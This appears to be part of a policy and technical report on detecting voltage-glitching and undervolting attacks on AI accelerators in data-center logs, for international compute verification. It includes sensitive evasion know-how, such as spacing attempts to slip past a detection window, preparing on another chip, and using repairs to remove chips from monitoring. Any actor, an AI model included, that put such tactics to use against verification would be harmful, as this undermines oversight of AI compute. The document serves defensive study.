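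### Before and after the crash

Undervolting and wear both tend to produce corrected errors first and a crash later. One B200 GPU swapped 254 faulty memory rows for spares over about 55 days. The number rose slowly at first and then passed 200 within a week. Operators had to replace the GPU, although it never reported an Xid error.

Corrected errors from an undervolting attack should stop once the voltage returns to normal, whereas worn-out memory should get worse. The location of the errors also helps distinguish the two, because the GPU's main memory has its own power supply.

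Recovery after a crash does little by itself to distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault. Of the four retry chains that got training running again on the B200 cluster, three needed only one retry. It is stranger for a chip to recover after hundreds of failed boots. A boot loop usually ends because somebody installs a working firmware image or replaces a part, and a complete record would include that repair. If a chip rejects the same firmware 577 times and accepts it on the next attempt, with no repair in between, an intermittent hardware fault is almost the only innocent explanation.

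### Why the features don't simply add up

It is tempting to treat each feature as a separate piece of evidence and multiply. The strength of a piece of evidence x is its likelihood ratio:

LR(x) = P(x | attack) / P(x | ordinary fault)

A ratio of 20 means the feature is 20 times as likely in an attack as in an ordinary fault. Multiplying the ratios of several features is valid only if the features are independent both among attacks and among ordinary faults.

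Many resets, regular spacing and an early stop are not independent features, so multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence for an attack. In an invented example, attacks always show all three features. One ordinary failure in 20 is a boot loop that also shows all three, and the other 19 show none. Each feature then has a likelihood ratio of 20, and multiplying them gives 8,000. The true ratio for the combination is still 20, because the three features always occur together.

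A verifier learns more from combining features that different ordinary faults can imitate. For example, a boot loop explains a regular series of early stops, but it doesn't explain why a glitch detector in another part of the chip triggered at the same time.

### An hour of resets under a Poisson test

Suppose that a chip resets every 3.14 seconds for an hour, which makes 1,146 resets. The B200 cluster had one failure per 204 node-days. The simplest test assumes that failures occur independently and at a steady rate, which makes their number in any period follow a Poisson distribution. If μ is the expected number, the chance of at least k failures is

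P(N ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μ^i / i!, with the sum running from i = 0 to k − 1

For one server and one hour, μ = 1 / (204 × 24) = 0.000204.

| Failures in the hour | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 2 | 1 in 48 million |
| 3 | 1 in 700 billion |
| 1,146 | about 1 in 10^7,239 |

The last figure is the chance that 1,146 independent failures would fall in the same hour. It is extremely small, but it does not rule out a single fault that caused all the resets, which is the serious alternative to an attack.

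If one failure in 100 started a boot loop of this length and speed, the chance of such a loop beginning on a given server in a given hour would be 0.01 × 0.000204, or about one in 490,000. That is over 7,000 orders of magnitude higher than the probability from the Poisson test. The one in 100 is an invented figure, because nobody has published the real one.

The B200 failures show milder clustering, with two of the ten that Lablup traced hitting the same server on the same day. Ten failures form 45 pairs, and with 63 servers and 55 days, each pair has a 1 in 3,465 chance of sharing both server and day. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one such pair would be about 1.3 percent. One coincidence is weak evidence, but it fits the general experience that a server that has just failed is likely to fail again.

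### How merging would hide the hour

Cui and colleagues merged identical messages in Delta's logs when they followed each other within five seconds. Doing the same here would remove the burst from the record. If every reset left the same message, all 1,145 gaps would be 3.14 seconds, short enough for the whole hour to be merged into a single error. The Poisson test would then be applied to one failure in that hour, and an average server has one failure every 204 days.

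The choice of a five-second window would also matter much more during an attack than it did on Delta, where longer windows gave similar results. If an attacker made one attempt every six seconds, a five-second window would leave 600 separate errors in an hour, while a 20-second window would merge them into one.

The merged record still keeps the time from the first message to the last, which is 3,595 seconds for this hour. On Delta, 95 percent of errors from unresponsive GPU system processors lasted less than 101 seconds, and 95 percent of uncontained memory errors lasted less than 341 seconds. A verifier who checked durations as well as counts would notice that this hour was unusual, though Delta's 17-day memory error would stand out even more.

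### Tests that allow for bursts

A better test compares two explanations directly and updates the comparison after every event. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score S:

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + ln[P(x(n) | attack) / P(x(n) | ordinary)])

Here x(n) is the latest observation. The score S rises when x(n) fits an attack better than ordinary faults, and falls when it fits ordinary faults better. It never drops below zero, so a long quiet period can't delay the detection of a later attack. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. If the observations are independent and the model of ordinary faults is right, a threshold of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, gives an average of at least a million observations between false alarms.

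To apply this to resets, we can check whether another reset follows within ten minutes. During an attack on the Zen 2 chip, another reset follows unless the attempt succeeds, so the probability is 577/578. For ordinary faults, the probability depends on how long bursts last.

| Assumption about ordinary resets | Chance that another follows within ten minutes | Added to the score by each further reset | Further resets needed for an alarm |
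|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, one per 204 days | 0.000034 | 10.3 | 2 |
| Bursts of 10 on average | 0.9 | 0.104 | 134 |
| Bursts of 100 on average | 0.99 | 0.0083 | 1,661 |

If the test assumes that ordinary failures are independent, it raises an alarm after three resets in a row, which any technician could cause while trying to fix a server. If it assumes that they come in long bursts, even the full hour of resets isn't enough to raise an alarm. The 1,145 further resets in that hour give a score of 9.5, meaning they are about 14,000 times as likely under an attack as under an ordinary burst.

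That figure also assumes that an ordinary burst is equally likely to end after each reset. A real boot loop probably continues until somebody notices it, which could take all night. Suppose one ordinary burst in 1,000 reaches 1,146 resets. An attack on the Zen 2 chip has about a 14 percent chance of lasting that long, so the likelihood ratio for the length alone would be 0.14 / 0.001, or about 140. The frequency of very long boot loops therefore limits how much evidence the count provides. That frequency is unknown, and a more sophisticated formula can't supply it.

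An attacker can also exploit the ten-minute window by waiting 11 minutes between attempts. No reset would then count as a follow-up, and the average Zen 2 attack would take 4.4 days. A second CUSUM on daily totals would detect this, because the chip would reset about 131 times a day.

### A few crashes on a running processor

Attacks on a running processor need separate treatment because they lack most of these features. At least half of campaigns like Chen and Oswald's attack on a Xeon server would cause no crash. The attacker lowers the voltage until something goes wrong, so the time between crashes depends on the target program, the temperature and chance. The machine also restarts normally after a crash, so there is no early stop in the boot ROM.

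At the B200 rate, a given server has a 3.4 percent chance of at least one ordinary failure in a week and, under the Poisson test, a 0.06 percent chance of at least two. But one of the ten traced B200 failures came within a day of another on the same server, so a second crash is much less surprising than the test implies, and a verifier who investigated every pair of crashes would mostly find bad hardware.

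The more useful evidence is the chip's power draw between crashes. A processor at reduced voltage uses less power for the same work, over a third less in the tests by Omidi and colleagues. A chip that drew that much less power than its 59 neighbors in the same training job would be easy to find. Honest operators who undervolt chips to save power would probably do it to the whole fleet and could declare it in advance. An attacker could avoid the comparison by first removing the chip from the job.

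Short dips are much harder to see. Lablup's monitoring software collected measurements every 30 seconds, over a million times the length of a 20-microsecond dip. Only a sensor on the chip could respond in time.

Anik, Danger and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Failures and Attacks via Digital Sensors*, simulated a digital sensor next to a small encryption circuit. The sensor uses a chain of gates, like the replica circuits in some commercial chips, and responds to voltage and temperature together. This avoids some needless alarms, because a hot circuit can still work if its voltage is high enough. Across 3,381 combinations of voltage and temperature, the sensor missed 25 circuit failures and raised 3 needless alarms. After seven years of simulated ageing, it was still right in at least 98.4 percent of cases, but needless alarms had become more common.

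The error rates are low because the sensor only has to recognize conditions under which the circuit fails. Anik and colleagues intend it to respond to harsh environments as well as attacks, and it doesn't distinguish between them. A verifier could learn from its output that the operating conditions were bad at a certain moment, but would then need the load, the supply and the neighbors' records to find out why.

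### Classifiers trained on glitches

A program could in principle learn to separate attacks from ordinary faults if it had labelled examples of both. The closest attempt on a chip is *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data* by Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues, who glitched a microcontroller at many combinations of strength, length and timing and recorded its clock signal each time. Of 10,488 attempts, 92.6 percent left the program's result unchanged, 6.0 percent reset the chip and 1.35 percent changed the result.

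They then trained a small neural network to sort clock recordings into three groups, and it got 99.2 percent of them right.

| Group | Share that the network recognized |
|---|---|
| No glitch | 100% |
| Glitch, chip keeps running | 99.91% |
| Glitch, chip resets | 96.82% |

These results are less relevant to a verifier than they look, because the first group contains only recordings from a healthy board with a steady supply. It includes no failing regulators, load steps or defective chips, so the network learned to distinguish glitches only from undisturbed operation. It might well classify an ordinary voltage drop as a glitch, since both disturb the clock.

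Gambra and colleagues also made the groups easier to separate by keeping only a narrow range of mild glitches and the stronger of the glitches that caused resets. They did this to balance their data, and it left roughly 2,000 recordings, about 450 of them free of glitches. Even if the network had classified all 450 correctly in testing, its true error rate on glitch-free recordings could be as high as 0.7 percent. Each recording covers 8 microseconds, so a detector running continuously with that error rate would report more than 800 glitches a second on an undisturbed chip.

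### Lessons from power grids

Engineers who protect power grids face a similar problem and have compared attacks with natural faults directly. When a line trips, the grid operator needs to know whether a storm or an intruder caused it, because the right response differs. *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Mississippi State University, points out that human judgment is less reliable for attacks because attackers try to disguise them.

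Power-grid research has labelled data of a kind that AI chips lack. *Machine Learning to detect cyber-attacks and discriminating the types of power system* (2023) describes 15 data sets containing measurements from four grid sensors, system logs and alarms from intrusion-detection software. Each entry is labelled as no event, natural event or attack, whereas the glitch classifier's data had no label for natural events.

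Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* that detecting a problem and identifying its cause are different tasks. They studied systems that manage solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. They argue that methods using only physical measurements tend to perform poorly, partly because failures are rare and some causes have far more examples than others. In practice, companies have analysts compare the measurements with software logs by hand, which is slow.

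Ahsan and colleagues partly automate this. Their program starts with the measurement that looked wrong and traces which inputs could have influenced it and which control commands depended on it. It then checks the logged events along those paths against known patterns. They tested it on five cases, including one chosen to explore when it gives the wrong answer. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the approach would suit a verifier, who also needs to know whether a physical event has a matching cause in the logs.

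An attack and a fault sometimes affect the measurements in the same way, and then no analysis of those measurements can separate them. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (Roy and Dey, 2023) proposes a mathematical criterion for telling the two apart and tests it in simulations. A failing regulator and an attacker who controls the regulator could be hard to distinguish for this reason, since both change the same voltage through the same part.

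Another approach is to model ordinary faults explicitly. Weimer, Pajic and Lee criticize earlier methods for detecting sensor attacks because those methods treat attacks and faults alike, although even a healthy sensor sometimes gives a wrong reading. The CUSUM test has the same weakness if its model of ordinary resets leaves out bursts.

### The experiment that nobody has published

None of these studies used logs from data-center accelerators, and a search found no other study that did. The argument that an attack could be recognized in such logs is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of research. Researchers who glitch chips record whether the attack worked but rarely report what the target itself logged. Data-center studies draw on years of logs, none of which contain a known attack.

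One experiment could join the two. A laboratory would take several dozen accelerators of the same model, install them in ordinary servers and switch on every available record, from reset counters and regulator faults to Xid errors and power draw. It would then collect three kinds of data:

- logs from authorized glitching and undervolting, including the failed attempts
- logs from ordinary faults that the laboratory causes on purpose, such as corrupted firmware, interrupted updates, weak power supplies and chips that data centers have returned as defective
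- logs from thousands of accelerators in normal service over many months

*A Machine Learning Approach to Online Fault Classification in HPC Systems* (2020) reviews several tools that deliberately cause errors in supercomputers, and notes that researchers commonly use them to develop automatic fault detection.

The deliberate faults are necessary because natural ones are too rare. The laboratory would need to test about 3,000 ordinary failures without wrongly flagging any to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the test wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000. At the B200 rate, 1,700 servers would take about a year to produce that many failures, and few would be boot loops, which matter most.

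The analysts should develop their test on some of the chips and then try it on others, preferably at a different site, without knowing which logs contain attacks. Otherwise, the test might only detect traits of a particular board or power supply. A second team of attackers should then learn how the test works and try to evade it, for instance by attacking more slowly, varying the timing or staging a plausible repair. A verifier would trust the test too much if it had been tried only against careless attackers.

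The third kind of data may be the hardest to get. Lablup could not release the logs of its 504 GPUs because of contracts and confidentiality, and other operators probably have similar restrictions. A regulator could make access to these logs a condition of a verification agreement, or ask operators to run the test themselves and report only how often the test raised an alarm.

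## How often would an alarm be wrong, and which attacks would raise none?

A test that rarely raises a false alarm on one server can still raise more than a verifier can handle across 100,000 servers. A less sensitive test would raise fewer, but more attacks would succeed unnoticed. Nobody has measured either error rate for AI chips, but assumed numbers can show this trade-off and how large the errors could be.

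### One false alarm per server every ten years

Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 nodes with eight GPUs each, and ordinary faults trigger the alarm on each node once every ten years on average. The owner of a single node would probably replace it before seeing a false alarm, but the whole fleet would produce 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries keep nuclear material out of weapons, carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024. Sending an inspector to check every false alarm in this fleet would take about three times as many visits.

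In its statistical tests for missing nuclear material, the IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm to a small value, such as 1 percent, to limit the number of false leads. That rate would be far too high for chips that report daily, because 100,000 chips would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. An average of one false alarm per chip every ten years corresponds to a rate of 0.027 percent per daily report.

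The false alarms would also arrive unevenly. A faulty firmware update that put 10,000 nodes into boot loops would cause a year's worth in one day. The verifier could treat these as a single case if all the nodes had received the same update.

### What share of alarms would be real

Let a be the number of attacks per node per year, d the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and f the number of false alarms per node per year. Bayes' rule then gives

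share of alarms that are real = a × d / (a × d + f)

In this fleet, f is 0.1. The table assumes d is 0.975, which is about right for an attack like the one on AMD's Zen 3 chip if the alarm goes off after 20 resets.

| Assumed rate of tampering | Real alarms per year | False alarms per year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 node in 1,000 per year | 97 | 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 node in 100,000 per year | 1 | 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

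Even if every attack raised an alarm, the share in the first row would rise only from 0.97 to 0.99 percent. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intrusions into computer systems, and adds that people still don't have a clear idea of how low the false alarm rate has to be. For half of all alarms in this fleet to be real, each node could have only one false alarm in about 1,000 years at the higher rate of tampering, and one in about 100,000 years at the lower rate.

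Even showing that a test was that good would be difficult. NIST's guidance for testing radiation detectors bases the length of a test on the highest acceptable false alarm rate and the required confidence. If false alarms follow a Poisson distribution, 30 node-years without one, such as 360 nodes for a month, are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per node in ten years. A limit of one in 1,000 years would take 3,000 nodes for a year, and one in 100,000 years would take the entire fleet three years. A short test at one site would also miss rare causes of false alarms, such as a bad update.

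A second, independent check would help much more than a slightly better alarm. Suppose it clears 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the real ones. At the higher rate of tampering, the verifier would be left with about 100 false alarms and 88 real ones a year, so nearly half would be real. At the lower rate, fewer than one in 100 of the remaining alarms would be real, but 100 cases a year are few enough to investigate properly.

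The second check must not fail for the same reasons as the first, so the timing of the resets would be a poor choice. Power measurements might be more independent, but their error rate is also unknown. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training, let alone how often it would misclassify an accidental fault as an attack.

### Attacks that succeed before the alarm

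Suppose the alarm goes off after a chip has had 20 resets that no maintenance or repair record explains. An attack avoids the alarm if one of the first 20 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of avoiding the alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^20.

If each attempt has a 0.13 percent chance of success, roughly the final rate on the Zen 3 chip, the attack succeeds before the alarm about 2.5 percent of the time, rising to about 18 percent if the chance per attempt is 1 percent. The successes Buhren and colleagues recorded were unevenly spaced, but over so few attempts this barely changes the results.

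A lower threshold would catch more of these attacks and cause more false alarms. The number of extra false alarms depends on how long ordinary bursts of resets last, and nobody has published data on that. In the table, we assume that halving the threshold doubles the number of false alarms.

| Unexplained resets before the alarm | False alarms per day | 0.13% attack succeeds first | 1% attack succeeds first |
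|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 10 | 55 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 20 | 27 | 2.5% | 18% |
| 50 | 11 | 6% | 39% |
| 100 | 5 | 12% | 63% |

Extending the assumption down to a single reset gives one false alarm per 183 node-days. The South Korean B200 cluster had one failure per 204 node-days, so the assumption is at least the right order of magnitude.

Lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 adds 30,000 false alarms a year. If there is one attack a year and each attempt has a 0.13 percent chance of success, the lower threshold catches one more attack every 52 years, or one for every 1.6 million or so added false alarms. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance, it catches one more for about every 225,000. A threshold of 5 would make sense only if a single missed attack were disastrous, or if the verifier could dismiss most false alarms automatically.

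When the IAEA decides how many items to sample in a nuclear inspection, it also accepts less than certain detection, commonly aiming for a probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the case. An alarm threshold of 20 would catch 82 percent of attacks that have a 1 percent chance of success per attempt.

The chance of avoiding an alarm also depends on how many chips an operator needs to compromise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses AI chips with built-in enforcement of agreed rules, points out that a few compromised chips are enough for some violations, but large violations require many. An operator with an 18 percent chance of avoiding the alarm on each chip has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of avoiding it on all five if five are needed.

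Five alarms might still not attract attention, because a site with 1,000 nodes would have about two false alarms a week. Even if false alarms occurred independently, about one week in 22 would have five or more. An operator who attacked 500 chips at that site within a year would add over 400 alarms to the usual 100, which would be hard to overlook. The alarm is therefore much better at revealing a large campaign than an attack on a few chips.

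### Attacks outside the logs

These calculations assume that every attempt on a monitored chip increases a count that reaches the verifier. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reports. Avellar and Grunewald describe this problem for location checks, which can't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

A node's silence is not suspicious by itself. Delta's GPU servers were out of service about 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the time, depending on the estimate. At that rate, 200 to 600 nodes in a fleet of 100,000 would be silent at any moment. If a chip has a permanent reset counter, its next report can reveal resets that happened during the silence. Without one, those resets may never appear in any record.

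Some chips may never report because no verifier knows where they are. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones. Finding these chips takes sales records, informants and other intelligence, and better logs wouldn't help.

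An attacker can also prepare on a different chip, so that the monitored chip records only the last part of the campaign. Good preparation increases the chance that each attempt succeeds. On the laboratory microcontrollers, the best search program eventually made a password check fail in 3.4 percent of attempts. An attack with that success rate would succeed before the twentieth reset half the time. Server chips are harder targets, but nobody knows how much harder they will remain as search programs improve.

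Other methods cause few resets or none. In the undervolting tests on a Xeon server, at least half of the campaigns would have produced a private key before any crash, so even an alarm set to go off after one reset would miss them. An attacker who reads a secret directly from the chip's memory may not disturb its operation. To detect such attacks, a verifier would need other evidence, such as corrected errors, a glitch detector's count or damage to the chip's package.

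### What a verifier could do with an alarm

With 27 alarms a day, the first response has to take little effort. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and note that arms-control treaties have used permanent commissions of experts for this. An operator could answer with the repair record, and the verifier could request extra signed reports from the chip over the following weeks. If a failed update or a replaced part explains the alarm, the case can end there.

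The next step in their proposal is a focused investigation, in which the verifier temporarily checks more of the site's chips, work and staff than usual. This takes up the operator's time too, so honest operators have a reason to keep good repair records.

The verifier could also quarantine the chip, accepting none of its reports until somebody had examined it. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the operator turns off hardware whose compliance nobody can confirm, and the verifier continuously checks that it stays off. If every alarm automatically removed a node from its job, the recurring Meta job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, with about 32,000 GPUs in 4,000 nodes, would have about one interruption a day on top of its usual nine. An operator would dislike this but could probably tolerate it.

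Destroying the chip automatically would be much more expensive. If each of the 10,000 false alarms destroyed one GPU, the fleet would lose 1.25 percent of its GPUs a year. Avellar and Grunewald cite an ordinary replacement rate of about 0.45 percent, based on Delta. Tamper-evident enclosures leave the chip working, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers them useful where people can inspect the chips and don't have to prevent misuse immediately.

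For a physical inspection, the owner could send the chip to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald propose randomly asking chip owners to send in particular chips within 24 to 48 hours, for example to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A reserve of replacement chips would limit the disruption. They want to confirm that the chips are still in the right country, but a verifier could use the same procedure after an alarm.

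Staff who receive the chip would have to guard against replicas and swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest turning the chip on and checking its cryptographic identity. This check would expose a replica but not a successful glitch, because a glitched chip still has its genuine key. The inspector would also need to read the permanent reset counter, preferably without relying on the security processor.

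Even a careful inspection may find nothing, since a voltage glitch need not leave damage. The verifier could then have the chip replaced without accusing anybody, though this would not undo anything the chip had already helped to conceal. If a second check had reduced false alarms to 100 a year, replacing every chip that raised one would add only about 3 percent to the fleet's ordinary replacements.

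An operator could also use ordinary repairs to take chips out of monitoring for as long as it liked. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45 percent, about ten of the fleet's 800,000 GPUs would leave service every day. To prevent such evasion, the verifier would need a register showing where each one went, and either evidence that it was destroyed or a new reading of its counter when it came back.

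Someone also has to authorize inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives this power to a council that initially consists of the United States and China. The council needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions. If approving an inspection counts as proactive, either country could block inspections of its own chips, even after a convincing alarm.

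### Operators' objections

The chip industry has already objected to simpler checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

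NVIDIA has since taken a step toward such checks. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. This weakens the argument that operators can't report on large fleets, but it doesn't show that they could report tampering reliably.

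Investigating alarms would probably cost more than collecting the reports. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that remote location checks would cost under $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. A chip that counted its resets could include the count in the same signed messages. Resolving the 10,000 false alarms at one working day each would occupy about 45 full-time employees, not counting the operators' own staff.

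Operators also worry about confidentiality, because detailed fault records could reveal how many chips a company runs, how reliable they are and when its training runs fail. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which NVIDIA denies. Security specialists say that location checks need not compromise customers' confidentiality.

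The chips' owner and the verifier can limit disclosure by agreeing in advance on exactly what the verifier receives. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Each chip could send only its reset count, or only whether that count had passed the threshold. Inspectors could examine the details on site under the owner's supervision, an approach that Baker and colleagues borrow from the IAEA. But with only a yes-or-no answer, the verifier couldn't compare chips remotely or notice a pattern that the threshold missed.

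The objection about wrongful suspicion is the hardest to answer because, with one attack a year, an operator who receives an alarm would be innocent about 9,999 times out of 10,000. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. If a similar rule treated every tampering alarm as grounds for suspicion, nearly all the notifications would be wrong.

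Nuclear safeguards offer a more cautious model. The IAEA can carry out a special inspection if a country's explanations and the agency's routine inspections don't give it enough information, but it must consult the country first. Consulting chip operators before inspecting them would protect honest operators, but it would also give dishonest ones time to prepare. Frequent false alarms also help dishonest operators, because a verifier who has heard thousands of truthful explanations about broken power supplies may believe an operator who lies about one.

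Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter operators from combining many ambiguous violations into a large one. That might work if most ambiguous findings were real violations. But at either assumed tampering rate, nearly all penalties based on the alarm alone would fall on operators with unreliable hardware.
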